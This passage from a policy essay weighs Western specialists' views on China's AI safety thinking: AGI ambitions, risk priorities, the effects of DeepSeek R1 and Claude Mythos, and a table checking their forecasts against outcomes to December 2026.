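Tracing who advises whom shows which ideas could reach the leadership. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* draws on Sheehan's research to argue that Chinese academics, journalists and corporate researchers bring foreign debates into the regulatory process. Their access does not mean that leaders agree with them, and people with other interests have access too. According to the Carnegie Endowment, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met both Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of R1's release.

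Surveys are rarer. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities in April 2024, and 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. The sample may include future engineers and officials, but it is weak evidence of current leaders' views, and the survey predates both R1 and Claude Mythos.

Funding is a less reliable guide to a specialist's conclusions than it may seem. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for *Red Lines*. ChinaTalk, in a job notice for the same funder, credits it with creating CSET, whose researchers have described Chinese military experts' worries about AI in detail. CNAS says it keeps full editorial control. Donors may influence the questions researchers ask more than the conclusions they reach. Schneider observes that funders worried about human extinction focus less on cyberattacks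 and lost jobs, which matter more in Chinese debates.

### Disagreements about facts

Specialists dispute whether Chinese companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Several Western experts long insisted that they weren't, but Thompson (2026), who interviewed a dozen specialists for *How China Thinks About AI*, finds that certainty weakening. Liang expressed his devotion to building AGI in leaked remarks to investors in May 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, an American think tank, thinks Chinese firms take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe.

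Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of AGI. Graylin heard Chinese laboratories define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and describe it as one long-term goal among several. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots and contact with the physical world, while Americans more often imagine a sudden software explosion. Someone who expects slow progress will worry less about losing control, even while pursuing a similar goal.

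Chorzempa adds that the Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers that can build on their American rivals' alignment and security work. This would explain some of their neglect of safety without implying that they are indifferent to catastrophe. The plan is still risky, because it works only if the Americans solve the problem in time and share the solution.

Specialists also disagree about why Chinese officials have worried less than Americans about AI-assisted biological and chemical weapons. Sheehan suggested, as a "half-baked take", that China feels less threatened by foreign terrorists. Gewirtz rejected this, saying the Party under Xi plans for the worst case more than any regime he can think of. He attributes the difference to assumptions about what AI adds to existing weapons, and he thinks those assumptions may be changing. If he is right, a convincing test showing that a model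 helps a novice make such weapons could change Chinese policy.

### Disagreements about weight

Most of the other disputes are about which parts of public documents matter. Remler illustrates what Beijing means by "safety" with two items from the second version of TC260's framework, "challenges to existing social order" and "supply chain safety". Sheehan and Singer point to its passages on weapons and loss of control. Both selections are accurate. Remler's better reflects what regulators enforced in 2025, while the subjects Sheehan and Singer highlight received more coverage in the next version.

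Chen's essay has divided its readers in the same way. Lee stresses that it begins with political security. In Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer says that it also dealt with some existential risks and indirectly accused American laboratories of hypocrisy. Chen ranked political security first, but that doesn't mean he dismissed the other risks. Schaefer concludes that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem.

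This distinction also affects the racing claim. Sheehan told Thompson that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. But he doubts that superintelligence would give the winner permanent dominance, and he says nuclear specialists find the idea hard to accept. If he is right, each side would lose less by slowing down than the racing argument assumes.

### After DeepSeek R1 and Claude Mythos

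R1 changed specialists' view of Chinese capability more than their view of Chinese attitudes. Singer's *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (October 2024) had recommended AI safety as one of the few areas where Britain and China could cooperate. After R1's release, weak Chinese safeguards became a direct problem for other countries. Sheehan and Singer paid close attention to the risks of open models in their work that year, and Remler took many of his examples from DeepSeek.

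Mythos, the model Anthropic announced in April 2026, made some specialists more hopeful about talks between the US and China. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer 2026) argued that talks could go differently this time because new models had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades. Sheehan compared Mythos to a bomb that had changed the situation. He had heard that some Chinese officials played it down as one more cyber problem and that others were badly shaken. In July, *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) recommended "AI safety in parallel" as a modest but vital step.

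In July ChinaTalk asked whether Beijing would panic when a Chinese laboratory matched Mythos. Z.ai's co-founder Jie Tang had predicted this would happen before the end of the year. By October Moonshot had come close to matching Mythos at hacking, and Beijing's most visible response was the draft export list, not an order to stop development.

Events have already tested several of the specialists' judgements:

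| Judgement | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Many observers, 2024: the Third Plenum clause heralded an institute that would test models | Wrong so far; CnAISDA tests none |
| Sheehan and Singer, October 2025: China would turn its framework into binding standards faster than the United States | Partly right; a mandatory standard for agents is being drafted, but none covers weapons |
| Sheehan, May 2026: very low expectations of a hotline | Too pessimistic on paper; the governments agreed on a channel in September but have published no rules for it |
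| Remler, June 2026: Chinese models could greatly speed up cyberattacks within the year | Probably right; GLM-5.3 came close to American models at finding flaws, on a different benchmark |
| Graylin, July 2026: proposals about loss of control were unlikely to gain traction | Doubtful; Xi called for cooperation on human control in Shenzhen, though neither side accepted limits |
| Kristy Loke, an Asia Society contributor, July 2026: Beijing had little reason to ban open models outright | Right so far; the October draft relies mainly on licences |

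Loke had also objected to analysts portraying Chinese leaders as reckless, anxious or rigid. The October draft fits her expectation that Beijing would prohibit clearly dangerous releases and leave room for others, though the draft covers only exports.

Chan told The Straits Times, in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, that a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and nothing that happened in Shenzhen contradicted his forecast. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could turn Beijing against open-weight releases. But judging by Beijing's response to COVID-19, she thinks it would close itself off and not share what had happened. If she is right, Beijing would not use the new incident channel when Washington most needed a warning.
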